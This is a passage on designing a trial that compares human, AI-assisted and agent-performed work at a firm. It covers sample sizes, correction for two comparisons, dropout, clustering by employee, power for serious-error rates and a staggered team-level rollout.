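This comes to about 167 tasks per group. The firm also wants to compare human work with AI-assisted work, and two comparisons give two chances of a false positive. Halving the accepted risk for each comparison raises the number to about 202 tasks per group. If one task in ten drops out, for example because a client cancels it, the firm needs to start with about 225 per group, or 675 altogether.

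If tasks in both AI groups average 96 minutes, the work totals about 1,170 hours, most of which the firm had to do anyway. The main extra work is grading, which would take another 675 hours if two graders spent half an hour on each deliverable.

Assigning each employee to one group would be simpler, because nobody would have to switch between methods, but it would require more tasks. If each employee does ten tasks and 20% of the remaining variation in time comes from differences between employees, the firm would need 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, times as many tasks. That is about 630 tasks and 63 employees per group.

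Even 225 tasks per group may be too few to compare rates of serious errors. If 5% of human deliverables and 10% of the agent's turn out to be badly wrong within six months, a trial would need about 432 tasks per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several firms could pool their results to reach that number if they agreed beforehand on what counts as a serious error.

The trial would also miss any benefit from reorganising work, because employees would keep their existing roles. To measure that benefit, a large company could let 40 teams redesign their work around agents, choosing 20 at random to start this year and the rest next year. It would compare the teams' accepted deliverables, total hours and later corrections. Results would probably look bad for the first few months while people learned their new roles, so the company should commit in advance to running the comparison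 for the full year.
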